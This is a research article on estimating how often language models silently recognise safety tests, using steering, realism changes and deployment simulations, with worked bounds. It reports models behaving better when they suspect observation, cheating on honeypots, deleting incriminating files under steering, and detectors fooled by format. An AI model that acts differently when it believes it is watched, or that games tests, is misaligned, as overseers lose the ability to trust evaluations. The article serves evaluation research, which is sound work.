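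The claim that silent recognition is possible at all has better support. The evaluation prompt made type hints more common even when the model could not reason, and they remained more common after resampling. In another organism, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering towards recognition increased test behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks. It also reports that voicing the recognition reinforced the change in behaviour. This fits the type-hint results, where the effect of the evaluation prompt was about four times as large when the model could reason. If ordinary models work the same way, silent recognition may distort a test less than voiced recognition, and assuming the same recognition effect *e* for both would be wrong.

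The detectors' failure is harder to interpret. Donnelly and colleagues consider their organism an easy case because it relies on conspicuous cues and reveals its recognition in the answer, so a method that fails on it should worry anyone who uses that method on a real model. But the organism may have learned to print § in response to exam-like layouts. A detector for the belief "someone is testing me" could then work properly and still fail to predict the marker.

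Probes can have the same problem with format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote ordinary deployment prompts in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Training the probe on pairs that separated format from context reduced this to 7.2%, but neither probe flagged the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench as evaluations. The marker is also common on exam questions and rare on HarmBench. If the probe and the marker both respond to the prompt's layout, agreement between them would be weak evidence of belief.

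The most serious limitation for alignment evaluations is that the marker hardly works on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or acts within a simulated organisation. In Agentic Misalignment, where a model can resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced, the original Qwen model voiced suspicion about the user's intent in 13.5% of runs. The organism printed the marker in 0.2% of runs, and in only 0.4% when the system prompt said that it was being evaluated. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, the marker rate averaged 1.2% over eight repeats without that statement and was 6.3% with it. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the low rates to the format of these tasks, which differs greatly from the organism's training data. A low marker rate on such tasks is therefore no evidence that the model failed to recognise the test. Validating a detector for these evaluations would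 require an organism whose marker also works when it is using tools.

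## What steering reveals about silent recognition

Steering experiments work on ordinary models, without training them to give a sign of recognition, and on the agentic tests where Donnelly and colleagues' marker fails. Researchers run the same safety tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing a direction linked to test recognition, and compare how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves more with the direction suppressed, recognition was probably preventing misbehavior in some of the normal runs. The size of the increase then gives a minimum for how often the model recognized the test.

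### From a change in behaviour to a lower bound

Suppose that suppression removes recognition completely and does nothing else. Runs without recognition then turn out as they did before, while the misbehaviour rate among recognising runs rises by the recognition effect, *e*. If *D* is the rise in the overall misbehaviour rate, then:

*D* = *a* × *e*

Since *e* can't be more than 100 points, *a* must be at least *D*. In other words, every run whose outcome changes must have been a recognising run. No more than *v* of all runs can be ones in which the model mentioned the test, so the rest of the changed runs were silent:

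*u* ≥ *D* − *v*

Suppose misbehaviour rises from 1% to 13% under suppression, and the verbalized rate in the normal runs is 5%. Out of 1,000 runs, suppression changed the behaviour in at least 120, so the model recognised the test in at least 120. It mentioned the test in only 50. Even if all 50 are among the 120, at least 70 runs contain silent recognition, so *u* is at least 7 percentage points.

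If recognition makes a model misbehave more, *D* is negative and its absolute value gives the same bound. If recognition reduces misbehavior in some runs and increases it in others, the changes partly cancel and the bound is weaker.

Subtracting all of *v* can also make the lower bound on *u* too low, because some runs with a remark may not be among those that steering changes. Researchers can avoid this by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. Each prompt then has one normal outcome and one steered outcome, and researchers can count how many outcomes changed among the prompts that drew no remark. If only 10 of the 120 changed runs contained a remark, the lower bound on *u* would rise from 7 points to 11.

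The bound needs a fairly large sample. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for a rise from 1% to 13% is roughly 5 to 19 points, and subtracting *v* from the lower end leaves nothing. With 1,000 runs in each, the interval is about 10 to 14 points.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a version of this experiment on 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented workplace scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong for its own benefit. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions, and in over 80% of runs it said it was being tested.

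Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Suppressing any of the 14 made remarks about testing significantly less common. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of runs, though most produced them in 1–5% of runs or not at all.

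The general bound on the undercount gives no information here, because 9 minus 80 is negative. But the runs used temperature 0, and Anthropic shows one case in which the outcome changed even though the normal response contained no remark about being tested. In this scenario, the assistant's company has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, a compliance scan is coming, and files can be deleted during a maintenance window without a log entry. The model normally refused to delete them. When Anthropic suppressed a direction contrasting a test with a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. If suppression acted only through recognition, the model silently recognised at least 1 of the 100 scenarios as a test. Anthropic calls the case "suggestive evidence", but a count of all such cases would have been much more useful.

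The high verbalized rate makes it possible to estimate the recognition effect, *e*. If the remarks were genuine, *a* was between 80% and 100%, so a rise of 8 or 9 points implies that *e* is roughly 8 to 11 points. Chance probably inflates this estimate somewhat, because it uses the most effective of 14 directions and Anthropic tuned the steering strength to make effects visible. Even before accounting for that inflation, the 95% interval for 8 misaligned actions in 100 runs is about 4% to 15%.

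### From a bound to an estimate

To estimate the recognition rate instead of bounding it, researchers need the recognition effect:

*a* = *D* / *e*

In the earlier example, *D* is 12 points. If *e* is 30 points, the recognition rate is 40% and the undercount is 35 points. The table shows how strongly both figures depend on *e*.

| Assumed *e* | Estimated *a* | *u* if *v* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 12% | 7 points |
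| 60 points | 20% | 15 points |
| 30 points | 40% | 35 points |
| 20 points | 60% | 55 points |
| 12 points | 100% | 95 points |

The experiment can't choose between these rows, because it measures only the product of *a* and *e*.

One way to get *e* is to measure the change among runs in which the model mentioned the test, where recognition isn't in doubt. But silent recognition may have a weaker effect, as the experiments on model organisms suggest. If the effect differs between the two kinds of run, the undercount is:

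*u* = (*D* − *v* × *e* in voiced runs) / (*e* in silent runs)

If the effect is 30 points in both voiced and silent runs, *u* is 35 points, as before. If the effect is only 15 points in silent runs, *u* doubles to 70 points. In that case, using *e* from voiced runs would make silent recognition look rarer than it is.

### Recognition that survives the steering

Suppression may fail to remove recognition in some runs. If it succeeds in a fraction *k* of recognising runs, the change shrinks to:

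*D* = *k* × *a* × *e*

The lower bound remains valid, because the model recognised the test in every run that changed. But the estimate is too low. In the example above, if suppression works only half the time, a 12-point rise with a 30-point effect means a recognition rate of 80%, not 40%.

A model organism can show how large *k* is. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* with the type-hint organism, whose behaviour outside tests they knew. They built the steering direction from the original model, before it learned to use type hints in evaluations, so the direction couldn't simply encode that habit. Steering made the organism act during tests as it would in deployment. They conclude that evaluators could use the same technique to make safety tests more reliable.

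The result is encouraging, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Donnelly and colleagues used a direction from the same 16 pairs of prompts on their own marker-printing organism. They added it at six layers, at 12% of the usual activation size in each. The last column of the table repeats the recognition rates implied by the marker and its error rates.

| Prompts | Marker, unsteered | Marker, steered towards deployment | Lower bound on *a* | *a* implied by marker |
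|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 21% | 100% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 37.9% | 25% | 76% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.2% | 12% | 16% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 0.9% | 14% | 24% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |

The lower bound holds in every row, but on MMLU it is less than a tenth of the implied rate. Steering removed over 90% of the markers on HarmBench, WildChat and EvalAwareBench but only 9% on MMLU, perhaps because the organism's reaction to exam questions is too strong for this amount of steering. Since *e* is close to 100 points for the marker, the formula gives a recognition rate of about 9% on MMLU, although the organism apparently recognised nearly every question as a test.

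Tim Hua has raised the more specific objection that steering could make a model less likely to write "this is a test" without removing its belief that it is being tested. The remarks would then disappear while the model continued to behave well, and a developer might wrongly conclude that recognition had no effect on the original results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research raises a similar worry that countermeasures in general could make awareness less visible rather than less salient.

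Some direct evidence supports this objection. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that steering in Anthropic's experiments on that model reduced verbalized awareness but had little effect on unverbalized awareness. The Sonnet 4.5 results are also consistent with the objection, because some steering directions made remarks about testing less common without producing any misaligned actions. These directions may have changed only the wording, although the model might also have lost the belief that it was being tested and behaved well anyway.

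How researchers build the direction probably matters. A direction learned from sentences about testing is likely to encode the habit of writing such sentences, while one built from prompts that differ in whether they describe a test is more likely to represent the situation itself. A developer could also increase the steering strength until remarks about testing stop completely, which would at least rule out obvious failures. But steering that strong may also reduce the model's general tendency to comment on its circumstances, so the remarks could stop for the wrong reason.

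Reading the activations during steering also doesn't show whether the model still recognizes the test. If a probe uses the suppressed direction, its score must fall, whatever the model believes. A tool that describes activations in words could make the opposite error, inferring a test from other information still present, such as a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, even if the model no longer makes that inference.

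Hua's objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust reassuring results, but it doesn't invalidate the lower bound. If steering leaves the belief in place, *D* is too small, and the bound is weak but still valid. Even if the model behaves worse only because it can no longer voice its suspicion, the runs that changed were still ones in which it recognised the test, and subtracting *v* already accounts for those that originally contained a remark.

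### Changes that don't come from recognition

The lower bound fails if steering changes behaviour other than by affecting test recognition. Strong enough steering might make a model behave worse even when it hasn't recognised the test, and every run changed this way would still count as a recognising run.

Steering with random directions can test for this. Suppose that suppressing the chosen direction raises misbehaviour from 1% to 13%, while steering equally strongly with random directions raises it to 4%. Then only 9 of the 12 points are specific to the chosen direction, and the lower bound on *u* falls from 7 points to 4. With several random directions, the highest rate among them is a safer comparison than the average.

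Anthropic ran this check on Sonnet 4.5 with ten random features scaled to the same size as the other features. None produced a misaligned action, which is good evidence against general disturbance as the cause of such actions. The random features also reduced remarks about testing, though by less, so a drop in remarks is weak evidence that a direction is related to tests.

Comparing against random directions can't rule out that steering also affects related traits. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" could make a model less wary of fraud, and so more likely to go along with a suspicious request in real use too. Anthropic also noticed that in the file-deletion case the steered model didn't reason about the deletion. When unsteered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, it usually does reason about what it's doing. One interpretation Anthropic offers is that steering made the model take every available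 action without much thought, which would mean that steering suppressed deliberation.

A comparison with directions for neighbouring traits, such as caution or distrust, would be more informative. Researchers could also apply the same steering to real sessions, where the model hardly ever suspects a test. In Anthropic's readings of 465 internal coding transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, about 0.3% of the model's turns showed unspoken awareness of evaluation and none mentioned it. If suppression made the model misbehave in 3% of turns in sessions like these, nearly all of that misbehaviour would have to come from something other than the loss of recognition.

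Steering in both directions provides another check. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe on three openly available models to distinguish reasoning about being tested from reasoning about the task. They then edited each model's weights to strengthen or weaken what the probe detected. They measured behaviour with 150 pairs of harmful requests that required a tool call, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University or for an invented "Test University". The table shows how often each model made the call.

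| Model and type of request | Unsteered | Away from recognition | Towards recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real names | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B, invented names | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, real names | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented names | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real names | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented names | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

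QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied less when steered away from test recognition and more when steered towards it. They may have assumed that nobody could get hurt in a test, which would make *e* negative. With only 150 requests of each type, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Suppressing test recognition roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance, but the edit may have weakened the model's refusals directly. Abdelnabi and Salem attribute the increase to hidden recognition, which would mean the model recognised at least 30.5% of the requests with invented names as tests. But compliance also rose slightly when they steered towards recognition. If recognition had been restraining the model, adding more of it should have lowered compliance or left it unchanged. The edits away from recognition could also be up to five times as strong as those towards it, and the main results include no comparison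 with random directions. The model still produced usable tool calls, so the edits hadn't badly broken it.

Even if the bound on *a* is right, it can't be used to calculate an undercount, because Abdelnabi and Salem measured remarks on prompts other than the tool-call requests. The unsteered Qwen3 model voiced awareness on 22.9% of the prompts in one set and 13.0% in another, HarmBench. Its rate on the tool-call requests could have been higher than either, and at 30.5% or more, the bound would no longer imply any undercount. On the prompts where Abdelnabi and Salem measured remarks, steering nearly eliminated them but didn't significantly change how often the judge marked the request as carried out. They suggest that long, partly compliant answers may have hidden a change. Hua's objection is another possible explanation, particularly since the probe was trained on sentences about being tested.

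*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* compared nine ways of building a steering direction for Kimi K2.5. Of the four taken from Anthropic's system cards, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on this model. It changed harmfulness along with awareness, so it can't show whether recognition caused the change in harm. A new direction, built to encourage thoughts about evaluation, could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. It is hard to explain through recognition alone why harm fell both when awareness rose and when it dropped. The same study suggests that this direction represents the tendency to verbalize awareness, which would make it a poor choice for estimating *a*.

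Steering strength affects both kinds of error, because weak steering leaves recognition in place and strong steering damages the model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength. Excluding broken outputs, as they and Anthropic did, is reasonable but can leave the overall rate of misbehaviour uncertain. If 20% of steered runs are unusable and 13% of the remainder show misbehaviour, the rate across all runs could be anywhere from 10.4% to 30.4%. A lower bound should count the unusable runs as unchanged by steering.

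### Later experiments on Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, mostly with automated audits instead of honeypots. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi, suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests indicate. Alternatively, it suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case doing so would also protect real users.

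The second interpretation doesn't invalidate the bound, since the model still recognised the test in the changed runs. But if it is correct, *D* exaggerates how much safer the model looks in tests than in use. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to check. One way would be to steer the model on real misuse attempts, because the second interpretation predicts that suppression would make it more compliant there too.

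Anthropic suppressed three directions in Claude Mythos Preview, each built from contrasting prompts. They represent recognizing a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Only the first corresponds directly to *a*, because a model in ordinary use can also believe it is being monitored. The control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Anthropic set the steering strength at a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer, roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's outputs noticeably strange.

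All three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made remarks about evaluation less common. The largest effect was on cooperation with human misuse. The grader's deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The random controls had weaker or non-significant effects. Even with suppression, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic ran these tests on an early version of the model, so the effects may differ in size in the released one.

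Average scores like these give a weaker bound than a count of misaligned runs. If scores range from 1 to 10, one run can change by at most 9 points, so the recognition rate is at least the average rise divided by 9. An average rise of 0.3 points would imply a rate of at least 3.3%. For deception, where no score exceeded 4, a run can rise by at most 3 points, so the same average rise would imply a rate of at least 10%. Publishing the number of transcripts that cross a fixed threshold would make the bound easier to calculate.

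Anthropic's activation readings suggest that recognition was much more common than such bounds could show. In audits of Mythos Preview that didn't openly mention evaluation, 28.7% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested. Steering could still change behavior only modestly if recognition has a small effect or if steering didn't fully suppress it.

The trend across models is hard to interpret for the same reason. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a review in which Mythos Preview lists as a concern that suppression increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. That could mean that Opus 4.7 recognises more tests, that recognition affects it more, or that Anthropic's steering directions work better on it. For Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models but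 "only modest behavioral effects". The high rate of verbalized awareness makes it unlikely that the effects are modest because recognition is rare, but where that finding rests on steering, they may appear modest because suppression was incomplete.

### Steering towards recognition

Researchers can also strengthen recognition, which in principle gives an upper bound on *a*. If steering only adds recognition where there was none, every run that changes must have lacked it before, so *a* is at most 100% minus the size of the change. When Donnelly and colleagues steered their organism towards evaluation on HarmBench, the marker rate rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. By this argument, the organism recognised at most about 64% of the prompts as tests before steering.

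A rise in grades under steering can't be used to estimate silent recognition if steering brings out recognition that was already there. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards evaluation on 1,000 MASK prompts and graded the outputs on their 0–3 scale. At the most effective setting, the average grade rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Since no grade can rise by more than 3, at least half of Qwen3-8B's outputs must have changed. If steering created the belief that the prompt was a test, the model had originally recognised at most half of the prompts as tests. If steering only made the model mention a belief it already had, the model could have recognised all of them, and the grades would be the same.

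Heidari and colleagues tried steering strengths up to the full average size of the activations, ten times the relative strength Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. At such strengths, a model may start writing about tests whether or not it recognizes one. The rise in grades shows that the direction can produce remarks about tests, but it is weak evidence about recognition in normal runs.

Steering away from evaluation didn't reliably lower the grades, as most of the models made almost no remarks about tests to suppress. Suppression experiments are hardest to check in models that rarely mention tests, because the usual sign that suppression has had an effect is a fall in those remarks.

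## What changes in realism reveal

Researchers can also change the test instead of the model. In a realism manipulation, they make a test look more or less like real use and compare the model's behaviour in the two versions. This needs no access to activations, so outside evaluators can do it, and it can't damage the model as strong steering can. Researchers can either remove signs that the scenario is a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient secret, or add a sentence stating that it is a test. Removing cues can give a lower bound on silent recognition, and adding the statement gives an upper bound on recognition as a whole.

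### Removing signs of a test

Suppose that removing the cues changes behaviour only by removing recognition, and never causes the model to recognise a test it would otherwise have missed. Every run whose outcome changes must then be one in which the model recognised the original version but not the realistic one. If *D* is the size of the change in the misbehaviour rate, in either direction, then:

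fall in *a* ≥ *D*

Recognition is either voiced or silent, so the fall in *a* is the fall in *v* plus the fall in *u*. This gives:

fall in *u* ≥ *D* − fall in *v*

The undercount can't fall by more than its original size. So if behaviour changes by more than the verbalized rate falls, the undercount in the original test was at least the difference between the two.

For example, suppose misbehaviour rises from 2% to 14% when researchers remove the cues, while the verbalized rate falls from 9% to 4%. Out of 1,000 runs, the model stopped recognizing the test in at least 120. The number of runs in which it said it recognized the test fell by only 50, so it recognized the test without saying so in at least 70 of the original runs, and *u* was at least 7 points. Like the steering bound, this bound needs a fairly large sample.

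Subtracting one verbalized rate from another largely cancels a judge's false flags, but not the remarks it misses. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would measure the 5-point fall as 4.4 points, which would raise the apparent minimum from 7 points to 7.6. Dividing the measured fall by sensitivity + specificity − 1 corrects this if the judge's error rates are the same on both versions.

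Rewriting a test can also introduce new cues. A detailed company inbox in which two emails contradict each other may look more suspicious than a crude one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs lose recognition and start to misbehave, while another 100 gain recognition and behave as before. *D* is then 10 points, although *a* hasn't fallen. The model must have recognised the original test in at least 100 runs, so *a* was at least 10%. In such cases, researchers should subtract all of the original *v*, as in the steering bound, not just the amount by which it fell.

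### Adding a statement that it is a test

An added statement works the other way round. If it changes behaviour only by creating recognition, and never removes any, then the model can't have recognised the test beforehand in the runs that change:

*a* ≤ 100% − *D*

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment of this kind on two of Anthropic's models. It used a honeypot task that offered a way to cheat and put one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

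The line moved Fable 5.2's cheating rate by 27 points, so the model had recognised the test in at most 73% of the original runs. This bound follows from the difference between the two percentages and the assumptions above, and is not peralice's own figure. A more careful bound would use the low end of the confidence interval for the change. If there were 100 runs in each condition, for example, the interval would be about 16 to 38 points, and the bound would rise to about 84%.

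To turn this bound into an estimate, we need to know how often the model cheats when it doesn't recognise the test, which nobody has measured. Suppose the line makes Fable 5.2 recognise the test in every run, and that the model cheats in 7% of runs where it recognises the test, with or without the line. The table shows what the recognition rate without the line would be.

| Assumed cheating rate without recognition | Implied *a* before the line |
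|---|---|
| 34% | 0% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 57% (Fable 5.1's rate without the line) | 46% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 71% |

The 57% row is the most interesting because its model is as inclined to cheat as its predecessor but recognises the test nearly half the time. Some of peralice's other observations fit this. On honeypots that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. These observations don't rule out the 34% row, in which the model never recognised the test before the line appeared.

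The result comes from one environment and one line, which peralice chose as the most "telling" change from earlier experiments. peralice calls the work "very tentative" and has softened the post's title, which used to describe the model as "Very, Very Paranoid". The 73% bound doesn't carry over to most of the honeypots. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on those, and a rate near zero can't fall much, so the same experiment's result would be consistent with any recognition rate up to 100%.

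Another problem is that the line reveals both that there is a test and that it measures behaviour. Fable 5.2 might already have assumed that it was in a coding benchmark, where only the score counts, and stopped cheating when it learned that someone was checking its conduct. In that case, 73% is an upper limit on how often it suspected a test of its conduct, but it could have recognised that it was in some kind of test 100% of the time.

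### What a null result can mean

For Fable 5.1, the line changed the cheating rate by only 4 points, which limits the recognition rate to at most 96%. The model may have already recognised the test in nearly every run, so it learned nothing new from the line. It may also have learned from the line that it was in a test and cheated anyway, or it may have ignored or disbelieved the line. The recognition rate could therefore be near zero or near the 96% limit.

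Making the same test more realistic by removing cues would help to separate the first two explanations. If recognition is saturated and affects behaviour, the cheating rate should change. If recognition has no effect on behaviour, neither adding nor removing cues should change the rate. Anthropic wants its models to behave in this second way, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. An invariant model would produce a null result in every experiment of this kind, even if it silently recognised every test.

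Researchers could learn more by running the test three times: once unchanged, once with a statement that it is a test and once with a statement that it is real. If the model believes both statements, and recognition affects all runs equally, misbehaviour can take the place of the marker in the correction used for Donnelly and colleagues' organism:

*a* = (misbehaviour when told "real" − misbehaviour unchanged) / (misbehaviour when told "real" − misbehaviour when told "test")

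If the rates were 40% when the model is told "real", 10% when it is told "test" and 19% when it is told neither, *a* would be (40 − 19)/(40 − 10) = 21/30, or 70%. As with the organism, the weak point is that a model that has noticed signs of a test may not believe it when told that everything is real.

An experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues comes close to this design. As Fadelli describes in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, they gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, along with a cue that someone might be monitoring the answers or that no one would be. Averaged over 32 values such as sympathy and autonomy, the models' rates of following the rule differed by about 5 to 50 points between the two cues. Statements about oversight can therefore change behaviour a lot. The experiment also had a third condition, but it included no rule,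 so it can't serve as the unchanged version in the formula. Monitoring also isn't the same as testing, since a company can monitor real use.

### When recognition makes models look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they compared had lower success rates in a safety evaluation than in comparable production situations, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests than in real use.

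According to the news site Infobae, the evaluation tested whether models respect warnings, and the production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the evaluation than in the production cases. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

If recognition were the only relevant difference between the two settings, these gaps would be values of *D*, and the model with the largest gap would have recognised tests at least 37.4 points more often in the evaluation than in production. But the verbalized rate fell by a similar amount or more. Even if that model's rate fell by only 33.5 points, the smallest fall that the ranges allow, the minimum for silent recognition would be 3.9 points. With almost any other pairing of gaps and verbalized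 rates, it would be zero. The study is strong evidence that behaviour differs between the two settings, but it provides almost no evidence that verbalized rates undercount recognition.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the evaluation was for. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they worked out that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought they had to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. The overall success rate was 46.1%. A model that thought it was being tested on prompt injection could mistake a warning in a file for a planted instruction and ignore it. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

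That pattern could have another cause, since confusing tasks might lead to both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success substantially, in opposite directions.

The null result for the bare statement is ambiguous in the same way as Fable 5.1's, but here there is more evidence for interpreting it. The models did respond to added text, because the stated objectives changed their behaviour. Saturation is plausible, since the models already mentioned the evaluation in most runs. If those remarks reflected real recognition, a statement could create recognition in at most 43.0% of runs for the model that mentioned the evaluation least often, and 16.3% for the one that mentioned it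 most often. If recognition changed the success rate by 20 percentage points in those runs, the overall change would be 8.6 and 3.3 points respectively, which a moderately sized experiment could miss.

The effects could also cancel. Suppose runs without recognition succeed 46.1% of the time, and the bare statement leads some of them to guess the right objective and others the wrong one, with the success rates above. If about 61% of these guesses are right, average success stays the same even though recognition has changed many individual outcomes. A small *D* is therefore poor evidence that recognition doesn't matter, particularly in a test whose purpose is easy to mistake.

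Research on harmful requests gives a similar result. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two kinds of remark that Qwen3-32B makes on the Fortress questions, those saying that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions and those saying that the user is testing its boundaries. In every steering condition tested, the model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it made the first kind of remark. This is an association, so it is weaker evidence than Hsu and Arnesen's intervention. But both studies suggest that the recognition effect *e* is an average over quite different beliefs, and that its sign can change with the model's guess about the test's objective.

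OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models which scored better on the evaluation still tended to do better in production. The test could therefore rank the models roughly correctly even though it misjudged how often each would succeed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only six models and Hsu and Arnesen could match production cases to the evaluation only approximately.

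### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can start from real use instead of removing cues from an artificial test one by one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next response. Graders then count misbehaviour in the responses to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in real use.

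Williams and colleagues tested whether models recognise these simulations by comparing GPT-5.2's responses in real conversations, in simulations and in six conventional test suites. They used other copies of GPT-5.2 as detectors. One read each complete transcript in a fresh context and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation. Another looked for reasoning that explicitly identified the situation as an evaluation of the acting model's alignment. A third looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

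| Source of the runs | Fresh copy calls it an evaluation | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
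| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The fresh copy classified an average of 99.72% of runs as evaluations, with the six suites weighted equally. As with questions put to a model after its run, the fresh copy's answers may not reflect what the acting model thought at the time, so subtracting the voiced rate from this average doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 silently recognised about 73% of the scheming tests. The fresh copy's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The monitor looked only for awareness of alignment tests, so the zeros for the capability tests don't mean that the acting model was unaware of them.

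The low figure for simulations is more informative. If a detector flags conversations as evaluations too readily, a flag is weak evidence that the model recognised a test, but the lack of one is fairly good evidence that it didn't. If the fresh copy can identify every test that the acting model recognised, GPT-5.2 recognised at most 5.12% of the simulations as tests. Even that figure is probably too high, since the detector flagged a slightly larger share of the real conversations. Williams and colleagues note that those false alarms mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

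A more general argument would also put an upper bound on silent recognition. If nothing in a simulation distinguishes it from real use, no model can recognise simulations as tests more often than it suspects a test in real use, whether or not it says so. This bound would not depend on interpreting the model's words or activations, but it is hard to show that no distinguishing sign exists.

Tools make that much harder, because an agent may read files, run commands and contact other services, and the simulation has to supply believable results. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tools' responses with help from the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 discriminator was then given a real and a simulated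 continuation and had to identify the real one. Guessing would pick the simulated one in 50% of pairs. The discriminator picked it in 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help and in 49.5% when it had all of it.

That is an impressive result for the average session, but it depends on what GPT-5.4 can notice. The model acting in the simulations was GPT-5.5, which may spot inconsistencies that its predecessor misses. OpenAI warns that simulated tool responses can reveal an artificial environment, and that the next generation of models may easily identify a setting that seems realistic to the current one. An upper bound based on indistinguishability therefore must be retested for each new model, ideally with a discriminator at least as capable as that model.

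Deployment simulation also shows how a behavioural difference can arise without recognition. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the real rate was 35.2. Treating the difference as a realism bound would imply that GPT-5.4 recognised at least 0.03% of the simulations as tests. Williams and colleagues instead suspect that the difference arose because they generated the simulated responses with different software from the production system. Because the behaviour is so rare in real use, the bound couldn't have been much larger even if GPT-5.4 had recognised every simulation.

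The forecasts were still useful overall. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

### A more realistic task is also a different task

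Each of these bounds assumes that a change in realism affects behaviour only through recognition. This assumption is the main weakness of the approach, because it is hard to make a scenario more realistic without also changing what the model has to do or how much harm it could cause.

In Abdelnabi and Salem's set of harmful requests, unsteered QwQ-32B's compliance rate was 33.5 percentage points higher when the names were invented than when they were real. If the names mattered only as cues that a request was a test, the model recognised at least 33.5% of the invented-name requests as tests. But the names also affect how harmful a request is. Forging a transcript from a real university, for example, is more harmful than forging one from a university that doesn't exist, so a model could refuse the real one more often for that reason alone.

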